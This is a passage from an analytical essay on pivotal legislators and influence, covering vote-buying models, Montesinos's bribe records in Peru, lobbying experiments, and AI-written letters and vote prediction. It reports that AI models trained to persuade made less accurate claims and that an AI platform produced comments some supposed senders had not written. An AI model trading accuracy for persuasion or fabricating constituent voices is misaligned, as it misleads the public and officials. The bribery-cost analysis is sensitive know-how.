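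A Speaker can sometimes delay a pivotal signer. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had promised to sign the first Epstein petition, won a special election on September 23, 2025. Speaker Mike Johnson didn't swear her in until November 12, and she supplied the 218th signature that day. The House passed the bill six days later by 427 to 1. No member was pivotal in that vote, but Johnson's delay in swearing in Grijalva had held up the bill for seven weeks while the petition was one signature short.

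Signers can also bargain. Anna Paulina Luna, the Republican behind the petition on remote voting, dropped it after Johnson agreed to let absent parents pair their votes with those of colleagues on the other side, according to The Washington Times (2025). Signatures have been public since 1993, so leaders can see whom to bargain with. Leader's Edge's *Industry Government Affairs Update* (2026) notes that they can now watch a petition grow and pressure signers. Lobbyists can read the same list, so they don't need a statistical model to find out who hasn't signed.

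A small group in the majority party can also block its leaders' agenda by voting down the special rules that bring bills to the floor. The minority usually votes against these rules, so a handful of defectors is enough. On June 30, 2026, Republican defectors helped defeat one. Roll Call's *Johnson appeases holdouts and unfreezes House floor* (2026) reports that Johnson restarted floor business two weeks later by satisfying members who wanted action on immigration and election bills. Defeating a rule requires no signatures and takes less time than a petition, but it only blocks other bills, so the defectors still need a concession to get their own bill considered.

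### The scheduler or the deciding voter

The status quo and the amendment rules determine whether an advocate should approach the chair or members near the chamber's median. Suppose the status quo is 60 and members can amend the bill freely. Moving the median from 50 to 55 changes nothing, because Sorensen, the chair, still prefers 60 and won't allow a vote. With the median at 50, releasing the bill would move policy to 50, so she would do that willingly only if her own ideal point dropped below 55.

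If the status quo is 30 and the rule is closed, moving the chamber's median from 50 to 45 lowers the most Sorensen can win from 70 to 60. Moving her own ideal point from 90 to 75 has no effect. She gets most of the benefit from the bill, but only the change in the median member's opinion affects the outcome.

The person who schedules a vote matters more when a majority would change a policy the scheduler wants to keep, and when going around the scheduler is slow or risky. The veterans' bill was in this position before its petition reached 218 signatures. The deciding voter matters more when the scheduler wants to pass something and is short of votes, as Senate leaders were when they negotiated with Lisa Murkowski in 2025. A narrow majority shifts influence from the scheduler toward a few members, because only a few defectors are needed to force a vote or defeat a rule.

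## What does it cost to buy a deciding vote?

The price of a vote like Lisa Murkowski's in 2025 depends on how strongly the member objects, who else could supply the vote, and whether anyone is bidding against the buyer. Economists have modeled each of these factors, treating both lawful concessions and cash bribes as compensation for casting a vote the member objects to.

### One buyer and no rival

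Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, modelled a lobbyist who wants to change the status quo and can pay each legislator a different amount. A member at ideal point z compares the proposal x with the status quo s, and a yes vote costs:

Payment = α(x − z)² − α(s − z)²

Here α measures how much members care about the issue. If the result is zero or less, the member votes yes without payment.

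Suppose nine committee members have ideal points at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, the status quo is 40, the lobbyist proposes 90, and α is 0.01. The members at 70, 80 and 90 already prefer the proposal. The member at 60 would need a payment of 5 to support it, the member at 50 would need 15, the member at 40 would need 25 and the member at 10 would need 55. The lobbyist needs five votes, so the cheapest plan is to pay the members at 60 and 50 a total of 20. The larger payment goes to the median member, who is the most reluctant of the five. The lobbyist pays nothing to firm supporters, who need no payment, or to firm opponents, who cost too much.

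A less ambitious proposal is much cheaper to pass. If the lobbyist asks for 70 instead of 90, four members support it without payment and the median member's vote costs only 3. Snyder therefore finds that policy ends up between what the lobbyists want and what the median member wants.

The lobbyist also saves money by knowing where each member stands. If the lobbyist had to offer everyone the same amount, winning the median member would take an offer of 15, and the members at 60, 70, 80 and 90 would collect 15 too. The total cost would rise from 20 to 75. Good estimates of ideal points are therefore worth money to a buyer, but a plan that secures exactly five votes fails if the estimate for any one of those members is slightly too optimistic.

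### A rival who bids last

A bare majority is also vulnerable to an opponent with money. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that when a second buyer can respond, it is often cheaper to buy more votes than the bill needs.

Suppose nine members decide by majority and don't care how they vote. A buyer makes offers first, and then an opponent can spend up to 10 to win members back. If the buyer secures only five votes, the opponent needs to turn one member, so the buyer must pay all five 10 each. If the buyer secures six, the opponent must turn two, so paying each member 5 makes that cost 10. In general, a buyer who secures m votes must pay each member 10/(m − 4). The last column of the table adds 5 to each payment, for members who need 5 before they will vote yes.

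| Votes secured | Members the opponent must turn | Total cost, indifferent members | Total cost, reluctant members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 75 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 23.3 | 58.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| 9 | 5 | 18 | 63 |

If members are indifferent, the buyer does best by paying all of them. If they are reluctant, each extra vote costs at least 5, and the cheapest coalition has seven members. Large coalitions become the cheapest option again when the opponent has more to spend. If the opponent could spend 60, the buyer would pay all nine reluctant members a total of 153.

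The buyer pays coalition members so that none is cheaper for the opponent to win back than the others, because the opponent would target the cheapest. Members who already lean toward the bill therefore receive less or nothing.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. In reply, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) showed in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* that their result holds if the winning buyer leaves at least one coalition member unpaid. The arithmetic above does not depend on this result.

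The more serious objection concerns the order of bidding. Groseclose and Snyder argue that defenders of the status quo can naturally wait to see what they face, while supporters of a bill must hold a coalition together for months as opponents attack it. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman replied that nothing stops two interest groups from approaching legislators at the same time.

In work published in 2008 and 2009, Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky instead modeled two buyers who take turns raising their offers until neither wants to continue. In the example, suppose everyone knows that the buyer can spend 100 and the opponent only 10. The opponent gains nothing by starting, because it can expect the buyer to outbid any offer. The buyer may then win for very little, since it doesn't have to guard against a guaranteed last move by the opponent. In this setting,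 the price of a vote depends heavily on the gap between the two buyers' budgets.

### Students as lobbyists

Legislators rarely publish what they receive for a vote, so *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested the theory with 162 students in Zurich. In the main version, pairs of students played rival lobbies competing for seven computer-controlled legislators, who voted for whichever side left them better off. One student made offers first and the other responded. The table compares the theory's predictions with the average results in four of the games. In these games, the theory predicts that the first buyer always wins.

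| Opponent's gain from winning | Legislators' reluctance | Legislators paid: predicted / actual | Total offered: predicted / actual | First buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 / 5.6 | 25 / 69 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 / 4.9 | 128 / 149 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 / 6.3 | 109 / 126 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 / 3.8 | 238 / 141 | 49% |

Students bought more than the four votes they needed, and they bought fewer when legislators were more reluctant. But in the easiest game they spent nearly three times as much as they needed to, and in the hardest game about a third of first buyers offered nothing.

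In these four games, the students usually paid legislators equal amounts, as the theory predicts. In games where some legislators already favoured the bill, protecting the coalition required unequal payments, and only about a third of the students got these right. Fehrler and Schneider suspect that some of the apparent success came about because equal offers are easy to make. When both students made offers at the same time, the theory explained 10% of the variation in the number of legislators paid, compared with 42% when they took turns. Because the legislators were computer programs, the experiment tests how buyers behave but not how legislators respond to offers.

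### Paying only for decisive votes

In Dal Bó (2007), *Bribing Voters*, a lone buyer gets a committee to approve something every member opposes, for almost nothing. Suppose each of nine members loses 10 if a bill passes. The buyer promises 11 to any member whose yes vote proves decisive and 1 to any other member who votes yes. What a member gets depends on how the other eight vote:

| Others voting yes | If the member votes yes | If the member votes no |
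|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +1 | 0 |
| Exactly 4 | 11 − 10 = +1 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |

Voting yes leaves a member better off by 1 in every row, so all nine vote yes. The quota is five, so nobody is decisive, and the buyer pays 9 for a bill that costs the members 90. An official with sole authority over the bill would have demanded more than 10. If the buyer offered each member a penny instead of 1, the total would fall to nine cents.

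The result depends on a decisive vote being rare. Under a unanimity rule, every yes vote is decisive and the buyer would have to pay all nine members 11. It also depends on several other assumptions:

- The buyer can observe each member's vote. If votes are secret, the buyer can pay only according to the result, and Dal Bó shows that the price rises to full compensation for a majority, which is 50 here.
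- Members believe the promises. The buyer expects to pay 9 but would owe 55 if exactly five members voted yes, so members must believe that the buyer has the money and would hand it over.
- Members cannot make binding deals with one another. A spoken agreement to vote no doesn't help, because each member still does better by breaking it. If members could enforce fines on anyone who voted yes, they could raise the price up to the bill's full value to the buyer. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined parties can play this role.
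- No rival is bidding. Competition normally ends the cheap deal, though it can survive if entering the contest costs a rival something.
- Nobody enforces a law against it.

Dal Bó also assumes that members care about the result but not about their own votes. Real legislators have to explain their votes to their constituents. If each yes vote also lost a member support worth 3, the buyer would have to cover that for all nine, and the price would be about 27. If the lost support were worth 20, the cheapest plan would be to compensate five members in full, for 150.

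A buyer may be able to lower the price of votes by making them seem unimportant. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the case of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the panel. A juror who thinks the outcome is settled has less reason to refuse a bribe. A lobbyist who persuades legislators that a bill is certain to pass may get the same advantage without making conditional promises.

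### Peru's price list

Records of bribe prices are rare because the parties usually hide them. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, kept receipts, made recipients sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses this material to compare what he paid politicians, judges and media owners between 1998 and 2000.

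Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed 12 opposition members to change parties and five others to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues.

| Recipients | How many he needed | Typical monthly payment | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 10 of 69 opposition members | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
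| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | Every widely watched channel | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

The figure for judges is a rough estimate, because records for many of them are missing. Many recipients also got cars, help in court or jobs for relatives, which the monthly payments don't include.

McMillan and Zoido attribute the difference to how easily Montesinos could replace each recipient. He had 69 opposition members to choose from and needed only ten. Once he had 12, any one or two of them could leave and he would still have a majority, so none could demand more by threatening to quit. But a single television channel could expose the whole scheme, however many others he had bought. Channel 4 alone received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

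Montesinos paid television owners more than members of Congress, which supports the idea that people cost more when they can block the buyer on their own, but the comparison has weaknesses. Television owners were richer than members of Congress, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido also argue that Montesinos paid more because television could turn the public against the government. That would have made television valuable to him even if he had needed only some of the channels.

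Monthly payments are recorded for nine of the 12 members of Congress who changed parties, and the median is $20,000. Five members of Fujimori's own party also received $20,000 a month, and a sixth received $3,000. The members who switched and created the majority were therefore typically paid no more than most of the paid loyalists, whom a buyer in Snyder's model would not pay at all. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori had to pay allies because he had entered politics without an established party. The highest price, $50,000 a month, went to a congresswoman whom Montesinos described as a difficult negotiator. Her price seems to reflect her bargaining skill and her husband's position as a mayor more than the value of her vote.

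The payments were also nothing like the almost free purchase Dal Bó describes. Montesinos paid monthly, whether or not a vote was decisive, and members who openly switched parties risked their reputations. Since no court would enforce the deals, he relied on the monthly payments, which gave recipients a reason to stay loyal, and on tapes that could ruin them.

Montesinos knew the price of almost everyone in Peruvian politics, but he misjudged the importance of Channel N, a small cable station, and left it unbribed. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and its owners might have refused a bribe to protect their newspaper's reputation. In September 2000 it repeatedly broadcast a tape of Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, one of the 12. Other channels followed, and the government collapsed.

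### Projects for undecided members

Party leaders and presidents can also win votes lawfully by offering a road, a factory contract or a change to the bill's text. In *Greasing the Wheels*, Evans (2004) studied how district projects are used to build majorities in Congress. She examined highway projects, the 1993 effort to get the House to approve the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and local spending that Senate subcommittee chairs added to spending bills. In each case she tested whether benefits helped explain how members voted, and she concluded that projects often win votes.

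Such projects can also win support before the final vote. *Greasing the Wheels* points out that a controversial bill usually has to get past several obstacles first, and a member with a project in the bill has a reason to support it at each one. A coalition large enough to survive every stage will often be larger than the final vote requires.

More of these results show that benefits went along with favourable votes than show what a vote costs. Leaders may give projects to members who are already close to agreeing, as Snyder's model predicts, and some of those members would have voted yes for less or for nothing. Members who can credibly threaten to vote no may also have won benefits for votes they intended to cast anyway.

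Before the House voted in May 2000 on permanent normal trade relations with China, the Clinton administration bargained with undecided Democrats, as it had before the NAFTA vote. The American Prospect reported that Martin Frost, the third most powerful Democrat in the House, secured an agreement to preserve 5,000 jobs at a defence plant in his Texas district. That is a large concession for one vote, and Frost's rank may have helped him get it, since a senior member's decision can influence colleagues.

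The promises were not always kept. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposed both trade measures, examined whether the NAFTA deals had been honored and argued that pledges made over China were unlikely to be kept either. It reported that experienced members were warning newer ones about this, and that the administration's record was making new deals harder to strike. The group had a stake in the outcome, but its account fits the theory. A buyer who has broken promises must deliver the concession in advance or write it into the bill, as Murkowski's leaders did.

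NAFTA passed the House by 234 to 200, and the China bill by 237 to 197. In both votes, more than a dozen supporters could have changed sides without defeating the measure, so no single vote was decisive. The administration may have sought extra votes in case of late defections, or it may have misjudged how many it needed. The final count alone can't show which concessions the president could have avoided.

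## Does approaching chosen legislators change what they do?

Presidents and party leaders can offer a legislator a factory contract or a change to a bill's text, while most lobbyists can offer only information, practical help and campaign donations. Lobbyists also tend to avoid the members whom a pivot calculation would identify, and to spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them.

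### Whom lobbyists choose

Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found in 1963 that trade lobbyists worked mainly as a service for their strongest supporters in Congress. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reports that later studies show the same pattern, with groups concentrating on allies, avoiding opponents and seldom approaching undecided members.

If lobbying worked mainly by persuasion, undecided members should get the most attention. Hall and Deardorff doubt that lobbyists' arguments often change a member's vote. A member choosing between yes and no already hears from colleagues, party whips, committee reports and people at home, and doesn't need the long analyses that lobbyists bring.

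Donations also don't look like payments for votes. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that farm groups won votes with extra donations of only $180 per member during debate on the 1985 farm bill, and $130 in 1990. Hall and Deardorff remark that members were practically giving their votes away at such prices. Many research and public interest groups get meetings without donating anything.

In 1994 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and John Wright proposed that groups lobby their allies to counteract lobbying by the other side. They tested the idea on the 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court and concluded that groups lobbied friendly senators mainly to offset their opponents' efforts. In their model, however, both sides work hardest on a member who is 50% likely to vote yes and ignore one who is 98% likely to. Hall and Deardorff object that groups lobby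 their closest allies most.

Their explanation is that lobbying subsidises legislators' work. Members care about several issues and have too little time and staff for all of them. Suppose Novak, who has signed the petition to release the ferry bill, has ten staff hours a week to divide between ferries and school meals. A lobbyist offers an hour of research for every hour she spends on ferries. The same ferry work now takes half as many staff hours, so she can get more of it done without doing less on school meals, even though her opinions haven't changed.

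Such help can still influence a pivotal member indirectly. Novak could use the extra hours to draft the longer phase-in for island routes that Rask, the undecided member, wants before signing. A lobbyist would then have won Rask's signature by visiting only Novak.

Most of the evidence for this theory concerns whom groups visit and doesn't measure what their help achieves. Groups may also see friendly legislators more often simply because those legislators are more willing to meet them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a study of environmental, health, immigration and trade policy in Congress, estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on roll-call votes and tends to move members toward their districts' opinions. It also finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby members from conservative districts. But it uses donations as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it can miss groups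 that lobby without giving money.

### Getting a meeting

Lobbyists usually need a meeting before they can offer help or arguments. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better meetings. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking House cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. The sample was the 191 offices of all House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

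In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three with similar legislators and picked one office from each set at random. The group's email to that office described the visitors as donors. The emails to the other two offices were the same, except that they called the visitors constituents. The table shows how often the offices that received each version offered a meeting with someone at or above a given rank.

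| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The second row compares three offices out of 127 with eight out of 64. These numbers are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence on meetings with members themselves is weaker. The emails never said that the visitors had given to that particular member, so offices were responding to donors in general. Some may also have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

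Better meetings didn't visibly increase support. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the email. Kalla and Broockman say that nine is too few to tell whether access affects cosponsorship, and the House never voted on the bill.

### Emails, calls and polls

Constituents have no expertise to offer, but they can vote against a legislator. The political scientist Daniel Bergan tested the effect of their messages in two states. In New Hampshire, an average of about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing your representatives*, an online review of such campaigns.

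*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a larger campaign that Bergan studied with Rick Cole. In 2011 a Michigan health group was campaigning for a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

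The researchers could not detect any additional support from more calls. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so seldom on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. He expects smaller effects on well-known or partisan issues, because this bill got little news coverage and the parties had not taken clear sides.

*Writing your representatives* notes that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, while a congressional office typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. It still extrapolates from the two experiments to estimate that about 19,000 messages would bring a 1% chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress. This estimate could be wrong by a very large factor because it rests on two bills in two state legislatures.

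Even a real 12-point effect on a legislator's vote can barely change a bill's chance of passing. If the legislator has a 2% chance of being pivotal, raising the chance that they vote yes by 12 points adds only 0.24 points.

Legislators may also respond to learning what their voters think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their districts' opinion. An advocate could use honest polls this way only with members whose voters favour the advocate's side, because polls from other districts would strengthen the opposition.

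### Research from staff and from lobbyists

Several experiments tested whether facts about a bill can win support without pressure from voters. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), a legislative staffer gave state legislators research on randomly chosen bills. The research raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points, a 60% increase over the usual rate of just under 10%. For one bill that the research covered critically, support fell in both cosponsorship and the recorded vote.

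In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments in which real lobbyists had no such success with pending legislation. The first covered 81 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills on veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some members in person, and the staffer from Zelizer's earlier experiment gave others the same information. The other three took place in a northern state and concerned higher education funding. A college's lobbyist wrote to just over 200 legislators in each of two years, and the president of a trade association later wrote to 96 of 196 legislators.

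| Messenger and method | Sign of support | Without the treatment | With it | Estimated effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 1. Legislative staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| 2. College lobbyist, email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3. Same lobbyist, email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
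| 4. Association president, email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 (0) |

The estimated effects adjust for which bills each group was assigned. This adjustment reduces the staffer's advantage from 10 points to 4 because, by chance, the staffer was assigned two popular bills more often.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate. The difference between the two messengers' effects fits that explanation, but the staffer's own effect in this experiment is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be zero. The evidence that the staffer has an effect comes mainly from the earlier experiment.

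The college lobbyist's two experiments tested the effect of a research report, not of lobbying as a whole. Every legislator received a request to tweet support, and only some also received the one-page report. The report added nothing to the request, and members who received it in both years were no more supportive than those who never did. In the last experiment, the comparison group heard nothing from the president, and nobody in either group tweeted.

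### Members who follow each other

The calculation for the ferry bill assumed that members decide independently, but they take cues from one another, so approaching one member could have more effect than it suggests. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer studied a state legislature where most members shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. He randomized which members received research on a bill and tested whether a report to one member changed a suitemate's position. The effect on suitemates was about 80% as large as the effect on recipients. Legislators received the reports between weeks five and eight of a 14-week session. Recipients began to add their names around week eight or nine, and their suitemates followed from about week ten.

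The size of the effect is uncertain. In the second of the two studies behind this result, a staffer's briefing had an estimated direct effect of 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) and an estimated effect on suitemates of 6.4 points (standard error 3.0), according to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018). A briefing seems unlikely to sway a suitemate more than the person who received it, so the ordering is probably due to chance. Members also chose their own suitemates, who were often friends from the same party, and strangers may influence each other less.

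*Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) finds too little evidence to conclude that poll results spread among like-minded legislators in the New Mexico poll experiment. Alexander Coppock's 2014 reanalysis had concluded that they did, which nearly doubled the estimated total effect. He later found a coding error that had made all legislators look equally close in ideology, and the 2016 paper corrects it.

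If cues are as strong as Zelizer estimates, a lobbyist who can't get a meeting with Rask might do nearly as well by persuading Rask's officemate. Finding out whose opinion Rask trusts on ferries could then matter more than finding out Rask's own position.

### Why the results differ

The messenger seems to matter. Constituents have votes that legislators need, legislative staff work for the legislature, and lobbyists have an obvious interest in the outcome. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Alan Yan (2020) in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. They also report that Christian Grose and co-authors (2022) found lobbyists could raise legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points by taking a legislator's aide to dinner, but making the case to the aide in the capitol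 building didn't work.

The experiments also measured different actions at different stages. Michigan legislators had to vote anyway, while the northern legislators could choose whether to tweet. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived when the bills' contents were largely settled, and that lobbying may work better earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or a chair is deciding whether to schedule it.

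Chance probably explains some of the gap. State legislatures are small, so experiments on them can detect only large effects. Statistically significant results from such experiments therefore tend to overstate the true effect, and a 20-point gain from three emails may be an example. Camp and colleagues add that lobbyists, whips, news coverage and public pressure can't all have large, consistent effects on the same members, so legislators must ignore most appeals.

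Random assignment also measures the effect on an average member, while a targeter wants to know the effect on members chosen because they are pivotal. Camp and colleagues left party leaders out of the second experiment because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of the random draw. The last experiment excluded chamber leaders and holders of key committee posts. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the people whose scheduling decisions matter most. A pivotal member may be harder to influence than the average member because party leaders are also applying pressure, or easier because the member has a demand that someone can meet.

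### Amendments to the Affordable Care Act

Amy McKay looked for influence earlier in the process, in the Senate Finance Committee's work on the 2010 health reform law. She compared the written requests of 866 interest groups with the text of 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, using plagiarism-detection software to help find amendments that repeated a group's wording. She linked these amendments to campaign donations.

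A donation raised a group's predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted from 7% to 26%, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. The chair's draft of the bill met 41% of the preferences of groups that donated to committee members, compared with 22% for groups that did not. In a related paper, *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay finds that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others to have their requests introduced as amendments.

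*Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) argues that donations matter most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. Offering an amendment in committee fits this description because it takes only one willing senator. A group that wants a small change can therefore start with a friendly member, who need not be pivotal. Passing the amendment takes more votes, and most of the apparently innocuous phrases that drew interest-group money never entered the bill.

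McKay could not randomize donations, so the pattern may reflect groups giving to senators who already shared their aims and would have offered the same amendments anyway, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. The timing is some evidence against a purely innocent explanation, because lobbyists gave to senators working on the bill at the most useful moments. But it is clearer evidence of what the lobbyists hoped for than of whether the money changed what senators did.

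McKay's results describe, after the event, which groups got what they asked for from one committee on one bill. In their essay on microlegislation at Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier read her work as showing that computer models can predict an amendment's likely fate and the best way to get it adopted. Her results don't establish that much, because a forecasting system would have to be right about new amendments from other senators.

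### What former staff are selling

Many lobbyists once worked for the legislators they now approach, and their fees give another measure of what access is worth. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their lobbying revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge and skill had not changed, so the lost revenue must have depended on their connection to the senator.

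Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that when a legislator moves to a committee on a different subject, lobbyists with ties to that legislator tend to start working on the new subject too. This suggests that clients pay lobbyists partly for introductions to legislators, since a lobbyist is unlikely to become an expert on a subject just because a legislator they know has changed committees.

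Neither study measured what legislators did in return. Clients may overpay for connections that get them meetings and little else, which may be all the donors got in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. But if clients are paying for contacts, a program that identifies the right legislator replaces only a small part of the service.

### Machine-written letters

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices treat machine-written messages differently from human ones. In 2020 they sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote the rest. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on guns, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education.

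In one experiment, legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to the civic website Causes. Kreps and Kriner, who describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, report that the response rates didn't differ on three of the six issues. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3, so the remaining gap has probably closed.

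A reply shows that someone in the office thought the letter deserved an answer, but not that the legislator read it or changed a position, and Kreps and Kriner didn't measure votes. Their result and the Michigan one don't together show that machine-written letters would change votes. Offices can't easily spot such letters, and a few calls from voters did change votes in Michigan, but those callers were real people whom a legislator could question on the phone.

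Messages can also lose influence when they become easy to produce in bulk. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes how, with email, producing 10,000 messages came to cost about as much as producing 100. Advocacy groups then filled legislators' inboxes with duplicates and form letters, and staff had to find new ways to interpret them. Language models can now word each letter differently, so staff can no longer rely on repeated wording as a clue that letters came from an organized campaign. If offices respond by discounting all written messages, real constituents will lose influence too.

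The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that CiviClick, an AI-assisted advocacy platform, had generated more than 20,000 comments to Southern California's air-quality agency opposing limits on gas appliances. When agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written. The agency's board rejected the limits 7 to 5 in June 2025. The comments could have affected such a close vote, but industry groups and local governments were also lobbying against the limits, and nobody can separate the effects.

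### Persuading voters and persuading legislators

The strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from studies of the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point, which suggests that a detailed personal profile would help little in winning over a legislator. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

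In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested conversations with AI models about candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects among opposing voters in Canada and Poland were about ten points.

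Persuading legislators differs from persuading survey respondents. Respondents agree to the conversation, usually for a small payment, and can change their answer without consequences. A legislator may never see the message, since staff handle most of the mail. Members have often already taken a public position and must explain any change to voters and party leaders. Some, like Murkowski in 2025, hold out for a concession, and an argument can't replace it. A legislative office can also check what it hears, so a lobbyist who makes the less accurate claims that worked on respondents could be refused the next meeting.

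## How well can machines predict individual votes?

To work out whether one member is pivotal, a lobbyist must forecast how all the others will vote. In recent tests, programs predicted roughly 80% to 92% of individual votes correctly. But party membership alone predicts votes about as well, and many of the errors involve members who break with their party and can decide a close vote.

### From ideal points to language models

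An ideal point model can't forecast the vote on a new bill because it estimates a bill's position from the votes on that bill. In 2011 the computer scientists Sean Gerrish and David Blei addressed this problem by using the bill's text. Their program sorted the words of past bills into topics, learned how each topic divided members, and used a new bill's mix of topics to predict the votes.

Later programs described each member by a vector, a list of numbers adjusted to reproduce past votes. In a version Peter Kraft, Hirsh Jain and Alexander Rush published in 2016, the words in bills also had vectors, and the program predicted that a member would probably vote yes if the member's vector and the bill's vector pointed in similar directions.

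Other researchers added data on members' relationships by building networks that link members to the bills they co-sponsor and the donors who fund them. They then trained models to combine each member's vector with those of its neighbours in the network. Two members with the same co-sponsors and donors get similar vectors, even if they have rarely voted on the same bills. Some models also used tweets, news coverage and Wikipedia pages.

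*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) had a language model play each of 432 House members, using a profile of the member's background, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model assessed each bill as a legislator following their own judgement, as one following the voters and as one following party leaders, then chose a vote. The program first predicted the votes of the Speaker, the party leaders, the committee chair and members of related caucuses, then gave those predictions to the model when it played the other members.

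The version built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 91.3% to 92.1% of votes from the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. The best older method reached 86.5% when trained on only the earliest 20% of the votes, and 91.7% when trained on 60%. The language model's main advantage was therefore that it needed little data, which helps with newly elected members.

### What party membership already predicts

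Li and colleagues compared their program with five others but not with the simplest rule, which is to predict that each member will vote with most of their party. That rule is hard to beat in Congress. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) reports that all but a few members side with their party on at least 90% of party unity votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other.

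The researchers' results suggest that much of the program's success comes from learning the party line. Removing the step in which leaders vote first reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 80.7%, while removing the details of members' districts reduced it by less than a percentage point.

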